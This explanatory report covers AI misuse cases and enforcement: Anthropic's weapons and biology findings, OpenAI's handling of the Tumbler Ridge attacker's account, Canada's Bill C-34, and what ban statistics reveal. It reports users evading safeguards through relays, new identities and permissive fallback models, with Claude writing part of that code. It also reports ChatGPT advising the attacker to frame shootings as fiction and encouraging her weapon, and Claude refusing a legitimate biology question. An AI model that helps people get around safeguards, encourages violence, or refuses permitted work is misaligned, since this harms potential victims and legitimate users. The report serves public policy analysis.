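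The cell test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours the members went back to Claude to find out what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever deployed a working weapon.

The project reached a launch despite the blocked requests. Those requests could have served as a warning, but Anthropic does not say how many there were before it investigated, or how long the cell had been using Claude. It says only that it found the activity during internal investigations into suspected weapons development. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell still had everything it had already made, including simulation software that works offline.

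### Purchases for Russian defence customers

In the Russian procurement case, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look for suppliers, draft requests for quotes in three languages and write tender documents. The goods included German-made sensors, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrews. The case involved no weapons software, and all of these goods can have civilian uses. The user claimed that the sensors were for biomedical work. Anthropic writes that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

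The user did, however, describe the purchases as a way around European trade controls in briefings for a director, which Claude helped write. Together with the requests for quotes, the briefings were strong evidence of the purchases' purpose. Anthropic does not say whether they led to the discovery. The company banned the account and began watching for attempts to open new ones. For some orders, it could not confirm that the final customer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry.

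Vetting new customers might not have caught the other Russian group either. Its members, probably freelance programmers, opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start work on a swarm of armed drones until mid-May. They had used eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to them only for ordinary freelance work.

Anthropic has since launched new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives, which suggests that its earlier ones did not cover these subjects well.

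### What the biology classifier was built to stop

Anthropic already had a classifier for biological weapons, meant to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known weapons capable of causing a catastrophe. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections focused narrowly on certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tests indicated that the 2025 models could not meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research, so Anthropic had less reason to restrict experts' questions. It no longer feels able to say that about its current models.

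The people in all five biological cases were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. It does not claim that any of them meant to hurt anyone.

### The blocked application and the platform behind it

In May 2026 the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the chikungunya grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Anthropic's staff investigated because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. They found a covert platform that served dozens of life scientists and used a zero-retention service to hide their text. Anthropic writes that the request would normally have gone through this platform, so staff may have found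 it only because one request took an unusual route.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. The developer also reworked the fallback to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

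The chikungunya research continued too, and Claude helped edit its written results, which emphasised that the changes to the virus removed functions rather than added them. Anthropic nevertheless counts this among the cases in which its classifiers "robustly guard" the content they are supposed to restrict. That fairly describes what happened to the original application, but it fits the project less well, because Claude was editing its results a few weeks later.

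### Bird flu research on the weakest models

Also in May, Anthropic discovered a researcher who was using Claude from an unsupported region to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5. Both belong to what Anthropic calls its weakest class of models, which have lighter safeguards. Anthropic believes the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use the weaker ones.

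Anthropic judged that Claude had given limited help, mainly clerical assistance with analysing data and thinking up and designing studies. Designing a study is more than clerical work, but Anthropic says neither model could do expert-level research in biology. Although the project was at a very early stage, the material the researcher shared suggested that the group probably had physical access to the virus.

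Confining the work to weak models protects people only while those models stay weak. Haiku 4.5 is newer than Sonnet 4, and a company's least capable model tends to improve over time. Unless the stronger safeguards eventually cover these models too, researchers who fall back on them will get more and more help.

Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to this researcher, or whether the person returned after the ban.

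### Three projects that the classifier let through

A customer of the relay that served more than a dozen people used Opus 5 to draft an application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. Opus 5 wrote the entire application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plans. The research was to take place at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. The classifier allowed the application because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

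Opus 5 did far more here than the weaker models did for the bird flu researcher, but Anthropic does not estimate how much difference this made. A scientist with access to such a laboratory could presumably have written the application alone, so Claude may have saved time without supplying missing expertise. Anthropic traced the account's logins to infrastructure shared with accounts it had already banned, but it does not say whether it found the relay through this link or discovered the link later.

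The remaining two projects concerned toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to catalogue substances from animal venoms and to build software for designing improved versions. The stated goal was to find new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also included substances that can paralyse. The other researcher redesigned a range of toxins on a computer for a national research programme, also mostly for stated medical purposes. This researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep some descriptions vague.

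The classifier barely interfered with either project. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier targets known weapons and the work concerned new compounds, which could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic learned of the state's support for the research from what the researchers told Claude. It banned the accounts in May 2026.

Anthropic said it banned these researchers because they were using Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule and, judging by these cases, would rarely have triggered the classifier. Anthropic does not report whether anyone behind these three projects returned to Claude.

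### Why the text alone cannot settle the matter

Biological research is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve beneficial or harmful purposes. Two scientists could send Claude identical drafts of a grant application, even though one develops vaccines at a public health institute and the other works in a laboratory that secretly supplies a weapons programme. A classifier that reads only the text has to give both drafts the same score, so it can either block both and delay a vaccine or pass both and help the weapons programme. Because the drafts are identical, more training data would not help, and the decision has to depend on who is asking.

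Asking users about their intentions has limits too. Someone who knows that providers look out for weapons research can describe it as medicine, so users who openly state a wish to cause harm are usually unsophisticated. Other scientists may not know the real purpose of their work, and could answer every question about their intentions honestly while working on a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

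Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, prefers the term "multi-use" because biological research can serve civilian, defensive and offensive purposes. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that studying the pathogens in these cases was not suspicious in itself, because all of them are current public health threats. Research at a military institute does not imply a weapons programme either, since the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

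Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's connections, the source of the money, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme before judging whether a project belonged to one. Little of this is likely to appear in a prompt. Hacking is easier to judge because permission from the network's owner largely settles whether a test is legitimate, and no single document does that for research on a virus.

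### Thirty-five research efforts in 30 days

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

Anthropic does not say how many belonged to the second group. If there were, for example, seven, treating a link to one of these institutions as sufficient evidence of dangerous research would have flagged 28 ordinary projects alongside them, a precision of 20%. Even those seven would only have had the potential for misuse.

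The sweep probably gives a better picture than the five case studies of what scientists at such institutions do with Claude, because Anthropic picked the case studies for being notable. But it does not provide a base rate for biological misuse on Claude as a whole, because it covered only activity that Anthropic could connect with institutions it regarded as adversarial. It may have missed scientists who hid their employer well or who reached Claude through a zero-retention service.

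### Where refused requests go

Anthropic was much stricter with Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company expected many false alarms that would frustrate legitimate users. It accepted this because misuse of such a capable model could be catastrophic, and because the block allowed it to release the model for work in other fields.

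Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier allows, with advice from experts, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 then became available for more biology questions. But it still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it is not yet usable for professional research or drug development, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*.

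The switch to a less capable model is automatic by default. According to Anthropic's help pages, users who turn this off can edit a blocked message and try again, or send it to a weaker model themselves. This lets honest biologists keep working and keeps the conversation on Anthropic's service. However, Opus 5, the fallback model, drafted the orthopoxvirus application in an hour, and it still gives a trained scientist a lot of help with research that its own classifier allows.

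Other requests move from Anthropic's service to a competitor's, as those from the chikungunya researchers' platform did. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not name the competing model or say whether it answered. If it did, Anthropic's refusal may have done little more than move the requests to a service where Anthropic could no longer see them.

Honest researchers also have a reason to switch models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a small comparison made with Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist. They asked six models about a laboratory technique used in analysing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four models with published weights answered. Quick scored the best answers, from Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model, at 85%, and the answer from Opus 5 at 75%.

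One question and one grader are not enough to rank the models. But in this comparison, a legitimate scientist got a better answer from a model that anyone can download than from Claude. The blog's author had also found Claude's safeguards erratic. In a single week, Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

A refusal protects people only to the extent that the model refusing is more capable than the best model that would answer. For Quick's question it was no more capable, so the refusal was only a nuisance. For the hardest research tasks the difference may be much larger, and a refusal could deprive a weapons programme of real help. When users move to a downloaded model, the provider can also no longer log their requests, and so loses the kind of evidence that exposed the chikungunya platform.

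### How far the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow beneficial research and prevent harmful research when the two look alike. It would keep classifiers for the most dangerous content and offer advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users, through trusted access programmes. It also argues that providers need to retain data to detect misuse.

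Two former officials who read the report before its release found it alarming. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He wants only trusted researchers to have access to such models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens.

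Both go further than the published evidence supports. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found such work at a military institution concerning. According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use Claude for nefarious purposes.

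Koblentz thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. False identities and hidden locations can indicate that a project is secret, but scientists in blocked countries may just want the best tools for their research and careers. Another expert in AI and biosecurity, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European counterparts get. That explanation fits the venom catalogue better than it fits the researcher who wanted vague progress reports, although scientists sometimes have innocent reasons to keep unpublished work confidential.

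Outsiders cannot resolve this disagreement. They could look up many of the posts and articles in OpenAI's influence cases, but here they have only Anthropic's description of the projects and its estimate of how much Claude helped. Protecting the scientists is a good reason to withhold their names, but Anthropic also benefits from its conclusion, which supports the unpopular data retention rule it introduced in June.

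The argument about classifiers holds up despite these doubts, because it requires only that a harmful project could have produced the same text, not that any of the five scientists meant harm. Anthropic's argument that trusted access is the only safe way to offer these capabilities is weaker. Checking identities and employers would make it harder to gain access under a false name, but a scientist who held a real post and sincerely believed in the work, like many at Biopreparat, might well pass.

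The cases also provide little evidence about the danger that worries many specialists most. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts thought the main threat was that AI would make such work possible for less skilled people and states. None of Anthropic's five cases involves a novice. Perhaps few novices try, the classifier blocks them, or their attempts are too crude to count as notable. Anthropic's report contains no figures that would help decide between these explanations.

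Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the attempts. He was more troubled that these efforts were voluntary and that no American policy required developers to have their models assessed for serious biological risks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected to companies making value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. His objection applies to permissive decisions as well as strict ones, since Anthropic decided for itself both to let expert work on new toxins through its earlier classifiers and to block nearly all biology on Fable 5.

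## The Tumbler Ridge attacker's banned ChatGPT account

Anthropic informed the authorities after it found the biologists' covert platform. In June 2025, OpenAI considered going to the police about a ChatGPT user whose conversations involved gun violence, but only banned the account. About eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

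### From the flag to the second account

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the account in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, on February 26, 2026. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it because it did not see "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was its threshold for a referral.

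On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After the attack, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) information about the banned account. The company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account only when her name became public, and it reported that account too.

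OpenAI had a system for recognising people who open a new account after a ban for violent activity. O'Leary acknowledged that the system had missed the attacker's second account but did not explain why. The attacker was one teenager, without the resellers and thousands of false accounts that help organised groups return after bans. If her name helped OpenAI find the second account, the details she gave at sign-up might have been enough to connect it to the first.

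O'Leary does not mention any flag on the second account either. If Van Rootselaar wrote about similar things there, the classifiers that flagged her in June 2025 should have had another chance to do so.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what others allege

OpenAI has confirmed the automated flag, the human review, the ban and the decision not to call the police. It has also confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*.

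Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that OpenAI employees debated the case and that some urged the company to alert the Canadian police. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the people suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the authorities.

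The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled the safety team and only banned the account. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) reports in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved. If staff disagreed, someone must have made the final decision, but who did so and why remains unproven. A manager who read the conversations and honestly judged them differently would be much easier to defend than one who overruled the reviewers to avoid trouble for the company.

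Some of the information about Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT also comes from press reports. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two articles in the American magazine Mother Jones. In the first, from September, ChatGPT reportedly told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The second, from November, cites unnamed sources and describes ChatGPT calling an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advising her on how to improve it.

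A December court ruling gives these reports some support, because it refers to conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. If she had those conversations on her first account, the reviewers may have had stronger evidence than OpenAI's description suggests; if she had them on her second, OpenAI missed a clearer warning than the one it had caught.

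### The threshold for telling the police

OpenAI could ban an account for activity that fell well short of its threshold for a referral to the police. A post on the company's website, quoted by CP24, said OpenAI might contact the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", but did not commit the company to doing so.

The word "imminent" excludes many cases, such as someone who describes shootings in disturbing detail without naming a target, a weapon or a date. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June 2025. If so, they applied the rule correctly, but the rule was badly suited to a person who might become dangerous later.

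When OpenAI bans a user without referring them to the police, it also can no longer monitor what the user writes unless it recognises a new account, and the police do not know there was anything to monitor.

In her letter, O'Leary said OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, if there were other signs of imminent danger. Mental health and behavioural experts would help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account under the new rules.

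This was a striking admission, though the judgement is much easier to make knowing what the user went on to do. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the work began before the attack. If the company had then reviewed earlier bans under the new criteria, this account should have come up, but she does not mention any such review.

O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds. ChatGPT would direct users in distress to local helplines when their location was known. Giansante objected in May that OpenAI had not yet provided a plan for meeting its commitments on referrals.

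### Whether companies should have a duty to warn

The first argument for a legal duty to report is that a call to the police might have saved eight lives. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI had an opportunity to help prevent the attack, and that companies should not decide on their own whether to report such concerns. Giansante points out that the law already requires banks to report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals to report some dangerous patients. She argues that companies will tend to do nothing if they set their own threshold for reporting and face no consequences when they get a case wrong.

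Those comparisons are imperfect. A bank reports a transaction that took place, while a violent conversation may be about a novel, a game or a passing fantasy. A doctor has usually met the patient, but OpenAI's reviewers have only the text. If Mother Jones is right about the advice to present shootings as fiction, a user who describes a shooting as fiction may still be planning a real one.

Any threshold for police referral that is low enough to catch more attackers will also catch more harmless people. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts for violent conversations, and two of the users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, OpenAI refers ten accounts to the police, including one of the attackers'. Under a looser rule, it refers 200, including both attackers'. The police then have a chance to stop the second attack, but OpenAI has also reported 189 more people who would never have hurt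 anyone.

The harm from reporting someone who was no danger to others depends on what the police do. A phone call might be a minor intrusion compared with the benefit of preventing a shooting. Armed officers sent to the home of someone in a mental health crisis can frighten or injure them, and a record of the visit may affect them for years. People who expect to be reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some who would have taken its advice to seek help.

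It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented this attack. The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24. One more report might have changed little. But it might also have mattered more than usual, because the police, who had not seen the ChatGPT conversations, could have read it alongside a history that OpenAI did not have.

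Solomon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly discussed an intermediate arrangement in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. This would take the decision away from OpenAI and could spare the police many weak reports. It would also let outsiders read more private conversations, and someone at OpenAI would still have to choose which ones to send.

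### The risk of looking

A company that monitors its users may take on more liability than one that does not, since the latter could plead ignorance. 정 explains that once a company uses classifiers and human reviewers to pick out dangerous conversations, a court may regard it as in control of the danger.

If courts accepted that reasoning without limits, companies would have a reason to monitor users less. They could keep no text, as many business customers already want, or let software block an answer without any person seeing the exchange. Nobody at the company would then know about a user like Van Rootselaar. A duty that applied only to companies with actual knowledge of a threat could make such attacks harder to prevent. Requiring companies to take reasonable steps to detect threats would remove this incentive, but it would also considerably reduce users' privacy.

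정 does not think companies can give up detection. He argues that they should settle in advance what evidence justifies a referral and who decides, and keep a tamper-proof record of each decision. Such a record would have helped here, since the dispute is largely about who decided what. It would also give plaintiffs more evidence, which may make some companies reluctant to keep one.

A company that reports too readily could also face legal trouble. 정 gives the example of South Korea, where privacy law makes an exception for urgent threats to life, but what counts as urgent is open to dispute. A company there might face a privacy claim if it reports a user and a negligence claim if it doesn't.

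### Forty-one lawsuits

Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. That month, victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco. Another 30 followed around the beginning of September, from students, school staff and others who said the attack had harmed them psychologically. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

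British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on September 21. The province wants compensation for what it spent after the attack and a court order requiring OpenAI to improve how it handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence. If it wins that order, a judge could shape a referral policy before any legislature does. The local school district and others also filed claims, bringing the total to 41 by November.

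The plaintiffs mainly argue that OpenAI was negligent in not warning the police, and that ChatGPT, particularly the GPT-4o model, was a defective product that went along with violent thoughts and reinforced them when it should have discouraged them. The defect claim does not depend on a duty to warn, so OpenAI could defeat the negligence claim and still have to defend its model's answers.

Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI first argued the cases belonged in British Columbia because they concerned the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs. British Columbia itself chose to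 sue in California, which does not help OpenAI's argument.

On November 18, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. The free speech argument fits what ChatGPT wrote better than it fits OpenAI's decision not to alert the police.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, had argued that OpenAI did have such a duty. He cited a California case requiring psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and said ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but it does not settle whether a company should have some duty when its product does part of a therapist's work. The psychotherapists' duty concerns people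 under threat, and the public evidence does not show whether Van Rootselaar had threatened anyone in particular by June 2025, which may be a harder problem for Stacey's argument.

The court may also have to decide how much weight to give OpenAI's own threshold. 정 points out that the law may still have required action even if a case fell short of a company's internal standard. The judge could find that the reviewers followed the policy but that the policy itself was careless.

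On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep all the chat logs sealed. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American law on stored communications. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applied to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of the logs on December 8, except for the material on weapons and explosives. The ruling did not decide whether the lawsuits can go ahead.

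### The Canadian bill

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on June 10, would require operators of the chatbots it covers to disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and the number of notifications they made. As introduced, the bill would not require companies to report dangerous users to the police. Details of individual notifications would go to a new Digital Safety Commission but stay out of the public version of the disclosures.

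The disclosure rule applies when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a much lower threshold than "credible and imminent planning", and the danger need not be imminent. But an operator could comply by reporting that it has no criteria and has notified nobody. Publishing the numbers would at least let outsiders ask why one company makes far fewer referrals than another of similar size.

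If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill would require the chatbot to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Regulations could add other measures for these situations, which might conceivably include a duty to notify the police. According to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, operators would not have to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can break off a conversation only if something detects the user's intention, so operators could not avoid monitoring altogether. They could leave the detection to software and never have a person read the conversation.

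British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the law could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that the law already goes too far, and objects to chatbot companies becoming intermediaries between users and the police. It says that vague duties, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would give companies a strong incentive to avoid breaking the rules. Such companies may well report doubtful cases even without an explicit duty to report them.

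The bill was still before Parliament on October 19, when the government tabled a statement on how it might affect constitutional rights, including privacy and free expression. If the bill had been in force in June 2025, it might have made ChatGPT interrupt Van Rootselaar and offer her a person to talk to, but only if she had expressed an intention and not just described a scenario. OpenAI would still have decided whether to call the police.

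## What published enforcement figures can show

Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot operators to publish how often they notify the police. Some providers already publish other enforcement figures, such as how many accounts they ban. A ban total shows how often a provider acted, but not how much misuse there was or how much the provider missed.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes its figures every six months on a web page called the Transparency Hub. It chose to report banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, government requests for data, and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. In January 2026, it reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it reported 11.4 million, almost eight times as many (Anthropic,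 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The hub does not explain the jump in 2026 or break the bans down by reason. For the first two periods, Anthropic (2025) and its August 2025 update listed only usage policy violations as grounds for bans. Since January 2026, the listed grounds have also included violations of the terms of service and the supported regions policy. It is unclear whether the earlier totals already included bans on those grounds, so the four totals may not count the same kinds of bans.

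A student who uses Claude for homework in an unsupported country and an account that GTG-1002 used for espionage can each add one ban to the total. A breakdown by official reason would help, but it would not fully separate harmless users from dangerous ones. Anthropic banned the scientists in its five biological cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, so they would be counted under the same reason as the student.

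The total also counts accounts rather than people. Alibaba's campaign in the spring of 2026 used about 25,000 accounts, while a lone hacker may need only one. Anthropic's study of a year of cyber misuse covered 832 accounts, which equals less than 0.1% of the bans in the second half of 2025 alone, so hacking with Claude could double without visibly changing the total.

### What a rise in bans can mean

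Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model in the first half of a year and the provider bans 500 of them. In the second half, it bans 800. If 1,000 accounts misused the model in the second half too, recall (the share of misusing accounts that were banned) rose from 50% to 80%. If 2,000 did, recall fell to 40%, and the number of misusing accounts that escaped a ban rose from 500 to 1,200. The provider would publish a figure of 800 bans in either case, and it would not know which had happened.

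Growth in the number of users could also explain part of a rise in bans. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it was a year earlier, so it probably had many more accounts. The hub does not give the total number of accounts, so readers cannot work out what share Anthropic banned.

Appeals give some evidence of precision. The success rate roughly tripled in 2026, either because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it reviewed appeals more generously. If users who did not appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, since an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a reseller with thousands of spare accounts. But it is probably higher than 42,000, because some innocent people do not appeal. Appeals do not help to estimate recall,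 because abusers whom Anthropic missed were never banned.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its revenue came from customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms. The share was 5% to 7% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic gave the estimate in a filing for its stock market listing, where it also warned that stricter enforcement might affect revenue and growth.

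This measure gives most weight to heavy users, such as companies copying the model, and none to someone using a free account to plan an attack. It also leaves out customers whom Anthropic failed to identify. But unlike the total number of bans, it shows that Anthropic could lose a lot of money by enforcing its rules more strictly.

### Child-safety reports

Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it gave the number of reports instead, which was 15,079. One report can cover several pieces of content, so the last figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

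Detection changed over the same period. In August 2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known illegal images. By January 2026, it was also using classifiers, which can recognise new images. In the 2026 figures, Anthropic attributes 12,614 reports to hash matching, 2,018 to the classifier for new material and 193 to other concerns, such as grooming. These add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the gap on the hub.

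Even so, the breakdown makes these figures more informative than the ban total. It shows that the new classifier produced only about 13% of the reports. Anthropic could publish a similar breakdown of bans, showing how many came from an automated flag, a tip or a check of the user's location.

The growth in OpenAI's child exploitation reporting depends on whether one counts reports or pieces of content. OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Reports rose 79-fold and pieces of content 23-fold. OpenAI says that it may send several reports about the same user or content, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The same article notes that changes in a company's automated moderation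 or reporting criteria can also cause a rise.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft disclose

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is more than eight times Anthropic's number, but the companies differ in how many users they have and what those users can upload or generate. The page also counts government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests. It gives no figures for banned accounts, appeals (which users can make by email), or how often OpenAI itself contacted the police.

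OpenAI publishes more detail for the European Union. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes spreadsheets that sort moderation actions by type of violation, detection method and resulting restriction. If OpenAI removes an item and closes the account behind it, it counts two actions. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension count is higher than the number of users who lost access.

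The European report covers ChatGPT, its search function, customised versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the Sora video generator, but not the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and Anthropic notes that the official template does not always suit a service like this. Neither report would therefore include cases of API key misuse.

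Google's figures are harder to connect with AI. Google publishes figures on its reports to NCMEC but does not specify how many concern AI, according to Ars Technica. The tables of government orders in Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 have columns for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but none for Gemini. OpenAI's totals may not include misuse of its models through Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft does the monitoring.

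In March 2022, OpenAI said it was exploring the release of incident statistics. Two months later, it published the flag rate and precision for DALL·E 2 mentioned earlier, which were more useful than a ban total, but this was a single update on one product. Its regular publications since then have been threat reports on selected cases, totals for child safety and government requests, and the European spreadsheets. Its main transparency page still has no count of the kinds of misuse it discussed in 2022, such as medical spam.

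### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of how many cases are on neither. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If half do, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

The following numbers are invented. A provider finds 40 covert operations that used its model, outside researchers find 12, and 6 are on both lists. The provider found 6 of the outsiders' 12, or half. If it found half of all operations as well, there were 80:

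estimated total = 40 × 12 / 6 = 80

The two lists contain 46 different operations (40 + 12 − 6). The other 34 are on neither list. With such small numbers, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap. An overlap of 4 would raise it to 120, and an overlap of 8 would lower it to 60.

The calculation assumes that the two groups search independently, but providers and outsiders exchange tips. Anthropic says some of its leads come from partners and public sources, and OpenAI used Microsoft's findings to find Storm-2035's accounts. Suppose the provider found 3 of the 6 shared operations only because outsiders told it about them. Without those tips, it would have found 37 operations, with 3 on both lists. The estimate becomes 37 × 12 / 3 = 148, so the provider found a quarter of the total by its own methods, rather than half.

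Tips to the outsiders have a similar effect. If they found 3 of the shared operations only because of the provider's reports, their independent list has 9 operations, and the estimate is 40 × 9 / 3 = 120. Careless operators also inflate the overlap, because both groups find them easily. In all these cases, the simple calculation underestimates the total and so overstates the share the provider caught.

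Operations that only outsiders can see have the opposite effect, making the estimated total too high. Outsiders often cannot tell which company's model an operation used. If 4 of the 12 operations they found used a competitor's model, this provider could never have found those 4. The calculation should then use 8 operations instead of 12, which gives a total of about 53. The provider would have found three-quarters of them.

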